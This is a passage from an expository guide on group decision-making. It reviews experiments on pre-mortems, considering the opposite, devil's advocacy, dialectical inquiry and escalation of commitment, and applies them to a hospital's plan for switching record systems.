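Gary Klein, who invented the pre-mortem, helped to run its first controlled test. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students, divided among five conditions, to judge a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Those who did a pre-mortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

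*Premortem*, a 2020 report by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, separated the effect of imagining failure from the effect of imagining any definite outcome. The researchers told 53 students about a possible security breach at their university and said that everyone had five days to change an email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other.

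Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. McKinsey Quarterly says pre-mortems reduce overconfidence more than other methods do, but neither of these experiments could measure overconfidence, because nobody knew how likely the lockdown or the password plan was to work.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, Russo and a co-writer describe an older experiment that did have a known answer. Managers from the hospitality industry looked at a diagram of the ways a restaurant can fail, which showed only six of the twelve main causes. They thought that all other causes together accounted for 7 per cent of the chance of failure, when the true figure was 54 per cent. Warning people about this kind of error doesn't seem to help, but asking the managers to add causes did. Their error fell from 46 per cent to 23 when they added two causes, to 12 when they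 added four, and to zero when they added six.

This is good evidence that writing down missing causes moves people's estimates in the right direction, at least for a business whose causes of failure are well known. It is somewhat at odds with the result for the students who found it hard to think of twelve ways to fail an exam. The most likely difference is that the managers could easily think of six more causes. A team should therefore stop writing when ideas start to come slowly.

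### Whether it finds better risks

The pre-mortem's best result comes from an experiment that compared it with brainstorming among experienced people. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) describes the experiment, which Gallop and two co-workers first published in 2016. A black swan is a risk that is very hard to predict and could be catastrophic. The 101 participants were programme managers and engineers, randomly divided into teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then spent 45 minutes on a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which risks the original team had missed.

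Senior academics scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both scales. They also proposed more effective changes to the plan and were more likely to identify the risks that people on the real project had overlooked.

That last measure is much better than counting reasons, because the risks actually mattered. But the experiment was small, since 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams, and teammates influence each other. It also compared whole procedures, so if the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as brainstormers usually do, some of the advantage may have come from writing in silence rather than from imagining failure.

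Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with a similar method, in which people describe the worst case that could happen. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions, although the reasons fell into different categories. In a second experiment, 82 people evaluated a complicated, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The worst-case method also makes people think about failure, which probably explains why the difference was smaller than in comparisons with listing pros and cons.

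The same experiment found that groups thought of more solutions than individuals. Keysor and colleagues, who gave 43 students the password plan, found no significant difference between groups and individuals in how far a pre-mortem lowered confidence. They concluded that working in a group did no harm. But with so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate one. Someone who has to decide alone can still do a pre-mortem, but without learning what others know, which is much of the point of the exercise in a hospital.

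### Whether people act differently

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, ran the largest tests, with 2,345 people in three studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

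Confidence fell after the pre-mortem, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed their imaginary failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. People who had done a pre-mortem were also no more likely to use an opportunity to improve their results by doing more research or changing a prediction.

Blaming luck for a wrong basketball prediction is often correct, so part of this result may come from the subject matter. The participants were also working alone on their own goals, while a committee member has colleagues who will object if someone blames everything on the old supplier. Still, the finding that people did nothing differently is the most serious evidence against the pre-mortem, because a team holds one to change its plan. McDermott's extra question, about what each person can do, would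 turn attention back to causes people can control. That seems a sensible precaution, but these studies did not test it.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 48 army cadets in the officer training corps at Michigan Tech, who tackled six unfamiliar outdoor challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no longer to complete the course. A later analysis with 52 cadets also found fewer fouls with the pre-mortem and no change in the time spent planning or carrying out the plan.

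This is one of the few results about how well people carried out a plan rather than what they said about it. The reduction in fixation also suggests that a team that has just imagined failure lets go of a bad approach sooner. But cadets in a field challenge find out within minutes that an approach isn't working, while a hospital may not find out for weeks.

### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at a nuclear site

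The largest record of real use comes from Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. A contractor there tried the method soon after Klein's article appeared and listed 46 risks in about two hours. EFCOG collected the records of 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years. Each produced between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32 and a total of 1,232. For projects, the teams took about three and a half minutes per risk.

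Later in each project, the team used guide lists to look for more risks in each part of the work, from design and permits to testing. Of the 425 risks in the projects' final official registers, the teams had found 313, or 74 per cent, in the pre-mortems. EFCOG concludes that the pre-mortem is a far more efficient way to find risks than other techniques.

The records can't show which method is better. No projects used the part-by-part review alone, and the pre-mortem always came first, so any risk that both methods would have found was counted as a pre-mortem finding. Even if the review could have found all 425 risks by itself, 313 would still have been counted as pre-mortem findings, because the reviewers could only add what was missing. A fair comparison would have required half of the projects to hold the review first.

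The records do show that the exercise takes few resources and that it misses things. About a quarter of the registered risks, including some serious ones, came to light only in the later review. The raw count of risks is also a poor guide to a pre-mortem's value. Nineteen projects had graded their risks. If each had listed the average of 34, the total would be about 650, but only 313 reached the registers, so the teams must have dropped or merged about half.

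Hospitals have also begun to use pre-mortems. *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?* (Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, 2017) describes a written version at five American veterans' hospitals, where staff imagined, before a new nursing programme began, that it had failed. *A Novel Approach to Care Redesign Collaboration Between Emergency and Specialty Departments* (2025) describes a hospital that interviewed 18 people, asking similar questions, and included the schedulers and technical staff whose work would change. Both projects used the answers to adapt their plans, but neither was set up to compare its results with those of similar projects that did not use a pre-mortem.

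### What nobody has shown

No study seems to have randomly assigned real projects to have a pre-mortem or not and then followed them to the end. To reliably detect a rise in the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, such a study would need nearly 400 projects with a pre-mortem and as many without. At the rate Savannah River held pre-mortems, one site would take more than 150 years to hold that many. The case for the method therefore depends on how little time it takes, the torpedo experiment, the results from the cadets, and a fair amount of testimony from people who like it.

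A pre-mortem also doesn't supply alternatives, because participants explain why one plan failed and then repair that plan. If the hospital's committee had held one on the weekend switch in its first week, it would have produced a better weekend switch, with more helpers, a rehearsal and paper forms ready on every ward. The committee might also have felt that it had examined the matter thoroughly, when it had only refined its first plan. A pre-mortem should therefore follow the comparison of alternatives, not replace it.

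Sometimes the list contains a reason that nobody can fix. The team can then ask what kind of plan could not have failed that way. If the reason is "A fault hit every ward at once", for example, the team might decide to move the wards in stages. A pre-mortem can in this way send people back to look for alternatives, although the experiments measured reasons, repairs and confidence and did not test this use.

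### How pre-mortems go wrong in use

The most common way to waste a pre-mortem is probably to hold it too late. EFCOG observes that people feel less guilty about naming risks early in a project, when nobody can take it as criticism of work already done. After six months, anyone who says "the training was too short" will seem to be blaming whoever arranged it.

Teams can also make the list and then never use it. Each change to the plan needs one person's name and a date. The National Weather Service summary advises reviewing the list every three or four months, which suits a project that lasts for years. A twelve-week project would be over before the first review, so the hospital should review its list every week or two.

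Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have used pre-mortems on American defence strategies and recommend them, but in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* they also describe the political dangers. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts and says the team learned something new from every pre-mortem. But opponents inside the government can use the results to attack a plan, because it is easy to ridicule a strategy when its own supporters found a dozen major problems with it in an hour. The results, or just the fact that someone held a pre-mortem, can also leak to the press or Congress.

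Miller and Rosenblum propose holding the exercise quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. That protects the plan, but it makes it harder to act on what people say, and outsiders can't check how useful the exercise was. For a hospital, a written list is worth the risk. Patients' safety depends on someone following up on it, and a hospital that had foreseen a danger and kept no record would struggle to explain itself afterwards. The committee can leave who said what off the list.

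Miller and Rosenblum's remaining worry is that people will weaken the plan or prolong the discussion by trying to remove every risk. A plan with very little risk may also have very little benefit. A team can guard against this by estimating the cost of each repair and comparing it with the loss it prevents, as the hospital does next.

### The hospital's pre-mortem

The committee holds its pre-mortem on the ward-by-ward plan before signing anything. It invites a ward sister, a manager from a hospital that changed systems in stages, and a retired operating-theatre manager as the wild card. An administrator with no part in the project runs the session. "It is three months after the last ward changed over," she says, "and the whole thing was a disaster." The head of information technology reads out the first reason. After an hour and a half, the wall is covered with reasons, and the group has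 picked out four with stickers.

| Why the switch failed | Change to the plan | Who sees to it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who moved between wards had records in two systems, and some got the same drug twice | A pharmacy technician, on duty at all hours, transfers the drug orders of every patient who moves | Chief pharmacist |
| Two trainers left in the fifth week | Two ward sisters learn to stand in for them | Head of nursing |
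| The last wards changed over in the middle of the flu season | The first ward starts a month earlier | Head of information technology |
| One ward lost orders for two days, and nobody knew who could halt the work | The board names that person before the first ward changes | Chair |

The committee already knew that orders could get lost when patients changed wards, and it had allowed for this in its 6 per cent chance of a serious failure. But that figure only covers failures that send wards back to paper. The danger in the first row could arise even with both systems working perfectly. Each would hold half of a patient's record, and a nurse on the new ward could repeat a dose of blood thinner given on the old ward an hour before. This risk had also been making the chief pharmacist uneasy about weekend transfers.

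She estimates a 10 per cent chance of serious harm from this, and the finance director estimates that it would cost $3.0 million, counting the harm to patients, an investigation and the delay. That adds $0.3 million (10 per cent of $3.0 million) to the expected cost of the ward-by-ward plan, raising it from $5.1 million to $5.4 million.

Keeping one technician on duty around the clock for twelve weeks, in shifts, takes 2,016 hours and costs about $0.1 million at $50 an hour. The chief pharmacist thinks this would cut the chance to 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of $3.0 million is $0.06 million. The new total is 4.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.06, or $5.26 million. The repair is worth making because it costs $0.1 million and removes $0.24 million of expected loss. Spending $0.5 million on this danger would not be worthwhile, because the expected loss before the repair was only $0.3 million.

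| Plan | Expected total before ($m) | With the new risk ($m) | With the technician ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward by ward | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.26 |
| Parallel | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| All at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Extension first | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.46 |

The paid extension goes up too, because it also moves the wards one at a time. The other two plans don't change, since under both every ward uses the same systems on the same day.

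The ward-by-ward plan is still the cheapest. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If the technician made no difference, the total would be $5.5 million, still below the parallel run's. With the technician, the parallel run would be cheaper only if the chance of harm were above about 17 per cent. The weekend switch is now the cheapest if its chance of serious failure is below 13 per cent, where the threshold was previously 11. The ward-by-ward plan's extra staff hours rise from 6,000 to about 8,000, still the fewest of any plan except the extension, which would also need the technician.

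So far the committee has looked hard for faults in only one plan. That plan's total went up while its rivals kept their original estimates, and if the totals had been closer, that alone could have put a worse plan first. The committee therefore spends another half hour on the runner-up, the parallel run, and imagines that it has failed. The ward sister's first entry is that tired night staff fell behind and entered orders in only one system, so by the second week the two records disagreed. The parallel run has the lowest chance of failure in the table, 4 per cent, because every order is recorded twice. If staff don't keep that up, the figure is too low, and the committee has no reason to move the parallel run ahead of the ward-by-ward plan.

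## How to use opposing arguments and appointed critics

The pre-mortem found faults in the ward-by-ward plan but did not examine the judgments that ranked that plan first, such as the estimated 6 per cent chance of a serious failure. Most of the committee now believes in moving ward by ward, as it once believed in the weekend switch, so somebody needs to argue the other side. One person can do this in a few minutes, and management researchers have developed longer procedures for groups.

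### Imagining that the evidence pointed the other way

Considering the opposite means asking why a judgment might be wrong, or how the same evidence would have looked if it had favoured the other side. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. People in this position tend to admire the study that agrees with them and find fault with the other. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not correct this. It worked better to have them check, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had gone against them.

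Most people think they are being fair already, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing to do. The hospital's committee can ask itself a more specific question about the failures it counted at other hospitals. If the staged switches had failed more often than the weekend ones, would the members have accepted that result, or would they have said that those hospitals were badly run?

Pressure to be accurate can also help if it is strong enough. In an experiment described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people who expected to have their judgments compared with those of an expert panel and to justify them to other participants showed no bias in reading the evidence.

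### Arguing against a number

Considering the opposite can also weaken anchoring on a number. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) sent an experimenter with a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers. He asked each one whether a dent was worth repairing, and mentioned what he thought the car should sell for, telling some about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000. He told half of them that a friend thought this price was wrong, and asked them for arguments against it. Then he asked all of them what the car was worth.

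| Price the experimenter mentioned | Average estimate, no reasons requested | Average estimate after giving reasons against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The experts gave only one to three reasons on average, yet the gap shrank by two thirds. With 15 experts in each group, the size of the reduction is uncertain. The friend's opinion was also a hint, so an expert who heard that somebody thought 5,000 marks too high might have lowered the estimate without thinking of any reasons.

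In another experiment by Mussweiler and his co-workers, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, one of them Chancellor Helmut Kohl's re-election, after comparing each chance with 20 or 80 per cent. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. The estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, whichever number the students had seen. Among students who saw 80 per cent, those who argued that the event would happen gave even higher estimates than those who listed nothing.

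Listing reasons on one side shifts an estimate in that direction, which helps only if the estimate was off in the other direction. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that the method can make an accurate judgment worse. The hospital's committee doesn't know whether 6 per cent is too high or too low, so it should ask for two reasons on each side. For example, the figure may be too low because the hospitals it comes from had more pharmacists on duty, or too high because this hospital can learn from their mistakes.

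People who are sure of an answer are usually too sure. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), people who wrote down arguments against their answers to general-knowledge questions became less confident in those answers.

### Any plausible rival will do

The opposite of a plan is often hard to define. Moving ward by ward, for example, has no clear opposite, but people don't seem to need an exact one.

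Hirt and Markman started from the finding that people think an outcome is more likely after explaining how it could happen. In early summer 1993, they gave 115 baseball fans reports on the seven teams in one division. Most of the fans then had to imagine that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explain why. Some of them went on to explain how another team could finish first. All the fans then estimated the Expos' chances.

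| What the fans explained | Average estimate that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team they chose themselves | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Cardinals and Cubs were reasonable contenders, and explaining a win by either removed the effect. The Marlins were a new team that almost everybody expected to finish last, and explaining their victory made little difference.

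Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team much higher afterwards. Instead, they moved up the Philadelphia Phillies, a team nobody had asked them about, which went on to win the division. Hirt and Markman think one convincing rival makes people realise that the result is hard to predict and then start thinking about other possibilities.

This is another reason to keep sham options off the list. A committee that considers an implausible alternative, such as why the hospital might be better off using paper records for a year, will probably end up as confident in its favourite as before.

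In another of their studies, explaining a different version of the same result, such as a win by a different margin, was enough to remove the bias. So imagining a June weekend might make people less sure about a May weekend. But the researchers had created that bias only a few minutes earlier, and a committee that has favoured a plan for months may be harder to persuade.

### Why a long list can backfire

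The same approach also helps when people look back on events. After learning how something turned out, people tend to think they could have predicted it, an error called hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that considering other explanations for the outcome can reduce this bias.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found the reverse in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then asked these students what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result.

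| Group | Average chance given to the winning side |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result | 58% |
| Knew it and listed two ways the war could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew it and tried to list ten ways | 68% |

Trying to list ten ways the war could have gone differently roughly doubled the bias. These students thought of nearly nine on average, but found the task hard and apparently concluded that the war could hardly have gone any other way. In an earlier experiment that Sanna and his co-workers describe, people who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The effect reversed when people could blame the difficulty on music playing in the background.

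The two-item list did no harm, but the drop from 58 to 54 per cent could easily be due to chance, so this experiment is better evidence against long lists than for short ones.

Someone who runs out of reasons may not know enough about the subject. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people tried to list twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Their hindsight bias grew, unless they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. If a finance director can't think of a third way for drug orders to go missing, that is little evidence that no third way exists, and the chair should ask a pharmacist.

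The evidence that short lists make people more realistic about their own plans is weaker still. Sanna and Schwarz reported that students became less overconfident about an exam when they listed a few reasons they might do badly. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, a 2018 conference poster by Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, did not replicate this result. The poster does not settle whether long lists backfire. The evidence that they do comes largely from one group of researchers and needs confirmation from others.

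For now, it is sensible to ask each person for two or three reasons against the plan. The car experts changed their estimates after giving that many, and the task is easy enough that nobody will mistake difficulty in finding reasons for proof that the plan is right. A committee of eight can still produce sixteen reasons if each member writes two.

### Two procedures for a group

As usual, a specialist drew up the hospital's first plan and the other committee members considered it. Management researchers call this the expert approach and have compared it with procedures that require debate.

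In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks the plan:

1. Half of the group writes down the plan, with the facts and assumptions behind it.
2. The other half criticises all of it and explains why the organisation should not adopt it, without proposing anything else.
3. The first half revises the plan, and the two halves repeat the exchange until both can accept the result.
4. The group records the final plan and its assumptions.

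In dialectical inquiry, the critics also have to build something:

1. Half of the group writes down the plan and its assumptions.
2. The other half reverses the most important assumptions and works out the best plan that would follow if the reversed ones were true.
3. The two halves debate the assumptions.
4. The whole group decides which assumptions it believes and designs a plan to fit them. This may be one of the two plans or a new one.

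In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used either procedure made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily, which matters in a hospital where the same people must carry out the plan.

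Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, suggest that arguing helps groups make better use of what their members know. Groups that argued produced better work than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not. This is a modest gain, though, since the best member might still have done better alone.

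Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

Researchers disagree about which procedure is better. In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, but that those groups took longer to make a plan. Fjermestad's (2019) review of 52 studies, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, found that experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of managers supported dialectical inquiry. Managers are closer to a hospital committee than students are, but a case study can't show what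 the same managers would have decided without the procedure. Because the evidence is mixed, a committee can reasonably choose whichever procedure is easier to arrange.

### Whether a critic has to mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, argues that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant discussed compensation for an injured person with others who mostly favoured a low sum. One of them argued for a high sum, either as a sincere view or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both cases.

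Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter found more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, whether the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, disagreed with it, or kept quiet about it. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

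Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey report a similar result in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and found that real disagreement did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred.

A dissenter can improve a group's decision without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even when none of them had initially preferred the best candidate.

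The best defense of devil's advocacy is that a committee can't order someone to dissent sincerely. If everyone really agrees, the choice is between an appointed critic and no critic, and the appointed critic seems better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that had to combine scattered facts made better decisions with devil's advocacy than in free discussion. But the groups using devil's advocacy had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the facts are harder to piece together. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

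Nemeth's finding about devil's advocates is still a worry, because a committee that spends an hour thinking up answers to a colleague's scripted objections may become more confident in a bad plan. Drawing lots for the role would protect the critic from resentment, but it would also remind everyone that the critic is acting. The chair should therefore look for real disagreement first, by asking each member privately which plan they would choose, and appoint a critic only if nobody dissents.

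### What each method needs

The times below are rough guesses for a committee of eight.

| Method | Time | People | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | A few minutes | One | Not needed |
| Explaining how a rival could turn out better | A quarter of an hour | One | A plausible one |
| Devil's advocacy | One or two meetings | Two small groups | Not needed |
| Dialectical inquiry | One or two meetings, plus time to build the rival plan | Two small groups | The critics build one, or take one from the list |
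| Sincere dissent | Part of an ordinary meeting | One person who disagrees, and a chair who lets that person finish | The dissenter often has one |

A person deciding alone can use only the methods in the top two rows. A group that has considered only its first plan gains most from dialectical inquiry, because the critics have to produce an alternative, whereas devil's advocacy can leave the group with a better-defended version of the same plan.

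The hospital already has a sincere dissenter in its head of information technology, who proposed the weekend switch and still thinks it is the best plan. She and two colleagues spend a morning setting out the assumption she disputes, that nurses can safely work with two systems in the same building for twelve weeks. The pre-mortem's first reason for failure, patients getting the same drug twice, supports her view. The committee keeps the ward-by-ward plan because her argument does not bring the weekend switch's estimated chance of serious failure below 13 per cent. But it changes the order so that wards sending each other the most patients switch one straight after another.

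## How to begin the plan and set conditions for stopping

The hospital's committee is ready to adopt the ward-by-ward switch. Once its members adopt it, they will find it harder to change course, even if they have spent almost nothing and have good reasons to do so. So they should decide, before the first ward changes over, what would make them stop.

### Choosing is enough to make people persist

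Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that a random push might move the figure to a nearby square at any step. In the last round, the researchers had the program push the figure the opposite way as soon as a student took a step that favoured one restaurant, which left the other restaurant closer. Even so, 35 students carried on to the restaurant they had first headed for. A computer agent that only maximised its expected reward did so in none of 50 runs.

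In earlier rounds, some of the random pushes left the two restaurants equally far away. Students then kept their original choice 30 times out of 41, while the computer agent kept its choice 26 times out of 52. Students who had taken more steps before showing which restaurant they wanted were also more likely to stick with it. If the same holds for committees, those that deliberate longest may be the least willing to reconsider.

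Persisting in this game did little harm. When Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, 56 per cent of people persisted, and people took an average of 1.24 unnecessary steps. The share who persisted rose to 88 per cent among people who believed someone else was playing on the same screen, and to 92 per cent when someone really was, although the instructions said the players did not affect each other. Even a person reading a book in the room made people more persistent. A committee that reviews its plan in front of the whole board may find it especially hard to change its mind.

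In both experiments, people had at least begun to move. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) asked 56 adults which of two groups of characters they wanted to help, such as a family of lost kittens or a family of hungry ones. Helping meant doing a dull task, and one task in each pair was longer, for example 20 clicks instead of five. People who saw the tasks before choosing took the longer one in an average of 1.14 out of four rounds. Others chose first, learned that their choice required the longer task, and could then switch. They kept their choice in an average of 2.89 rounds.

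Some of them may have liked the lost kittens more. In the group that saw the tasks first, the family a person liked better would have come with the longer task about half the time. If liking explains every longer task that group chose, they accepted it for a favourite family in up to 57 per cent of cases. The other group persisted in 72 per cent of cases, so liking could account for much of the effect but probably not all of it. In a second experiment, people were less likely to persist after hearing that someone else had already helped the family they chose, but they still did the longer task 43 per cent of the time.

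### How progress hides the alternatives

People persist more as they get closer to finishing. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 volunteers filled nets with crab, fish or octopus. In each round they saw how much of each was on offer and took one kind. A net could hold only one kind and paid out only when full, so switching meant emptying it. The amounts on offer changed gradually and sometimes jumped.

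Compared with a model that looked ahead almost perfectly, the volunteers waited too long to empty a net. As it filled, they became less willing to empty it, and good offers of the other kinds lost influence faster than bad offers of the current kind did. In a separate memory task, the volunteers remembered a picture's position better when it showed what they were currently collecting. Those with the largest memory advantage for that picture tended to persist most.

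The researchers then gave the fishing game to 23 people with brain damage. Five of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain. These five persisted less than the other patients and filled each net in 0.76 fewer rounds on average. Five patients are too few to settle what this area does, but their results show that persisting slowed the other patients down in the game.

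This suggests that when a hospital is halfway through its switch, the committee will probably notice if the new system starts to fail, but may not notice if the old supplier halves the price of an extension.

The volunteers may have been reluctant to empty a net because that would waste what they had collected. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed that reason by letting players switch between three kinds of token at any time without losing any. The players collected tokens in sets of seven. In each block of 30 rounds, one kind was easier to get than the others, and the easy kind changed from block to block.

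Suppose a player has five cat tokens and two hat tokens when cats become scarce. Each attempt at a cat now succeeds one time in five, and each attempt at a hat four times in five. Finishing the cats will take ten attempts on average, and the hats just over six, so the player should switch to hats and come back to the cats later. But when the easiest kind and the most complete set were different, players more often chose the most complete set. Telling them how much the odds differed, but not which kind was easiest, reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it.

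Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the pattern by what they call momentum:

momentum = fraction of the goal completed × current rate of progress

This model predicted the players' choices better than rival models did, including one that looked ahead with imperfect estimates of the odds. In it, a set's appeal depends on the fraction completed, so a set with six of eight tokens is more attractive than one with two of four, although both need two more. Staff who have moved 15 of a hospital's 20 wards can easily think the job is three quarters done, even if the last five include intensive care and will take as long as the first 15.

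People are especially reluctant to change course when it means going back. *Doubling-Back Aversion* (Cho and Critcher, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,524 people either walked through a virtual world or did tasks such as listing words that begin with a given letter. Partway through, they could change to a quicker route or an easier letter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition*, 75 per cent of people in one of the studies changed to the easier task when the researchers presented it as a plain change, but only 25 per cent did when they described it as going back and starting again. People disliked both erasing what they had done and having a larger share of the task ahead of them.

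The easier route was the same length either way, so how people describe a retreat affects whether they choose it. A board will resist returning two wards to the old system if it sees this as undoing a month's work. It may find the return easier if the two wards were described in the plan from the start as a test with two possible results, one of them a return to the old system.

### When persistence is sensible

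Laboratory games may make persistence look worse than it is. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that people who keep to their goals save the effort of weighing up every option again. They are also less likely to give up a long project for a passing temptation, and other people can rely on them. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can ask a housemate to buy the pasta, and won't reconsider when they pass a takeaway. The hospital can't train nurses on 20 wards for particular dates if the committee reconsiders the whole plan every Monday.

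This defence is weaker when conditions change suddenly. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's simulations of their game, the momentum rule did almost as well as looking ahead when the odds drifted gradually, but it did worse when they reversed suddenly. Momentum is a reasonable guide during a project's ordinary delays, but a poor one after the new supplier goes bankrupt or a trial ward loses its drug orders.

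Persistence also keeps people committed to a goal whether it is good or bad. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly say that because goals are so stable, people need to choose ones that deserve long commitment. Their argument therefore doesn't justify persisting with a plan chosen only because it was the first that looked workable, and it is another reason to compare alternatives before choosing.

They also suggest how a person might stay committed to a goal and still notice when it is going badly. Instead of constantly comparing the current goal with every alternative, the person can compare it with one stored standard, such as an expected rate of progress, and reconsider only when it falls short. A written stopping condition works the same way. Before starting, people choose an observable event or date at which they will halt or review the plan, and they can work without reconsidering it until then.

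### Putting more into a failing choice

In 1976, in the classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer. Half gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, and the other half read that a previous officer had done so. All then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

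Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated this with 400 American adults and nearly identical materials.

| Who chose the division, and how it did | Average given to it in 1976 ($m of 20) | Average given to it in the replication ($m of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, and it declined | 13.07 | 8.41 |
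| The participant, and it recovered | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Another officer, and it declined | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Another officer, and it recovered | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Students in Staw's study gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. In the replication, bad results made people give less, and those who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half the money. But people still gave more to a division they had chosen themselves than to one that another officer had chosen.

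Staw thought that people escalate to justify their earlier decision to themselves. Dhanda and colleagues see their result as support for this, but a simpler explanation fits at least as well. People who picked a division had presumably seen something they liked about it and may have gone on liking it. That would explain why the gap between their own choice and another officer's was, if anything, larger after good results ($2.47 million) than after bad ones ($1.42 million), even though bad results gave them more to justify.

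An earlier replication with Polish speakers failed. Dhanda and colleagues also asked 568 people whether they would continue a bet on when a bus would arrive, and whether they had started the bet themselves made no difference to their answers. But when Dustin Sleesman and three co-workers pooled three decades of research in 2012, they found that people escalated more when they were responsible for the original choice, had already spent more, or were closer to finishing. Like other averages of published studies, theirs probably overstates the effects. The safest conclusion is that most people draw back after bad news, and the person who chose the plan draws back less.

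### Pressing on to land

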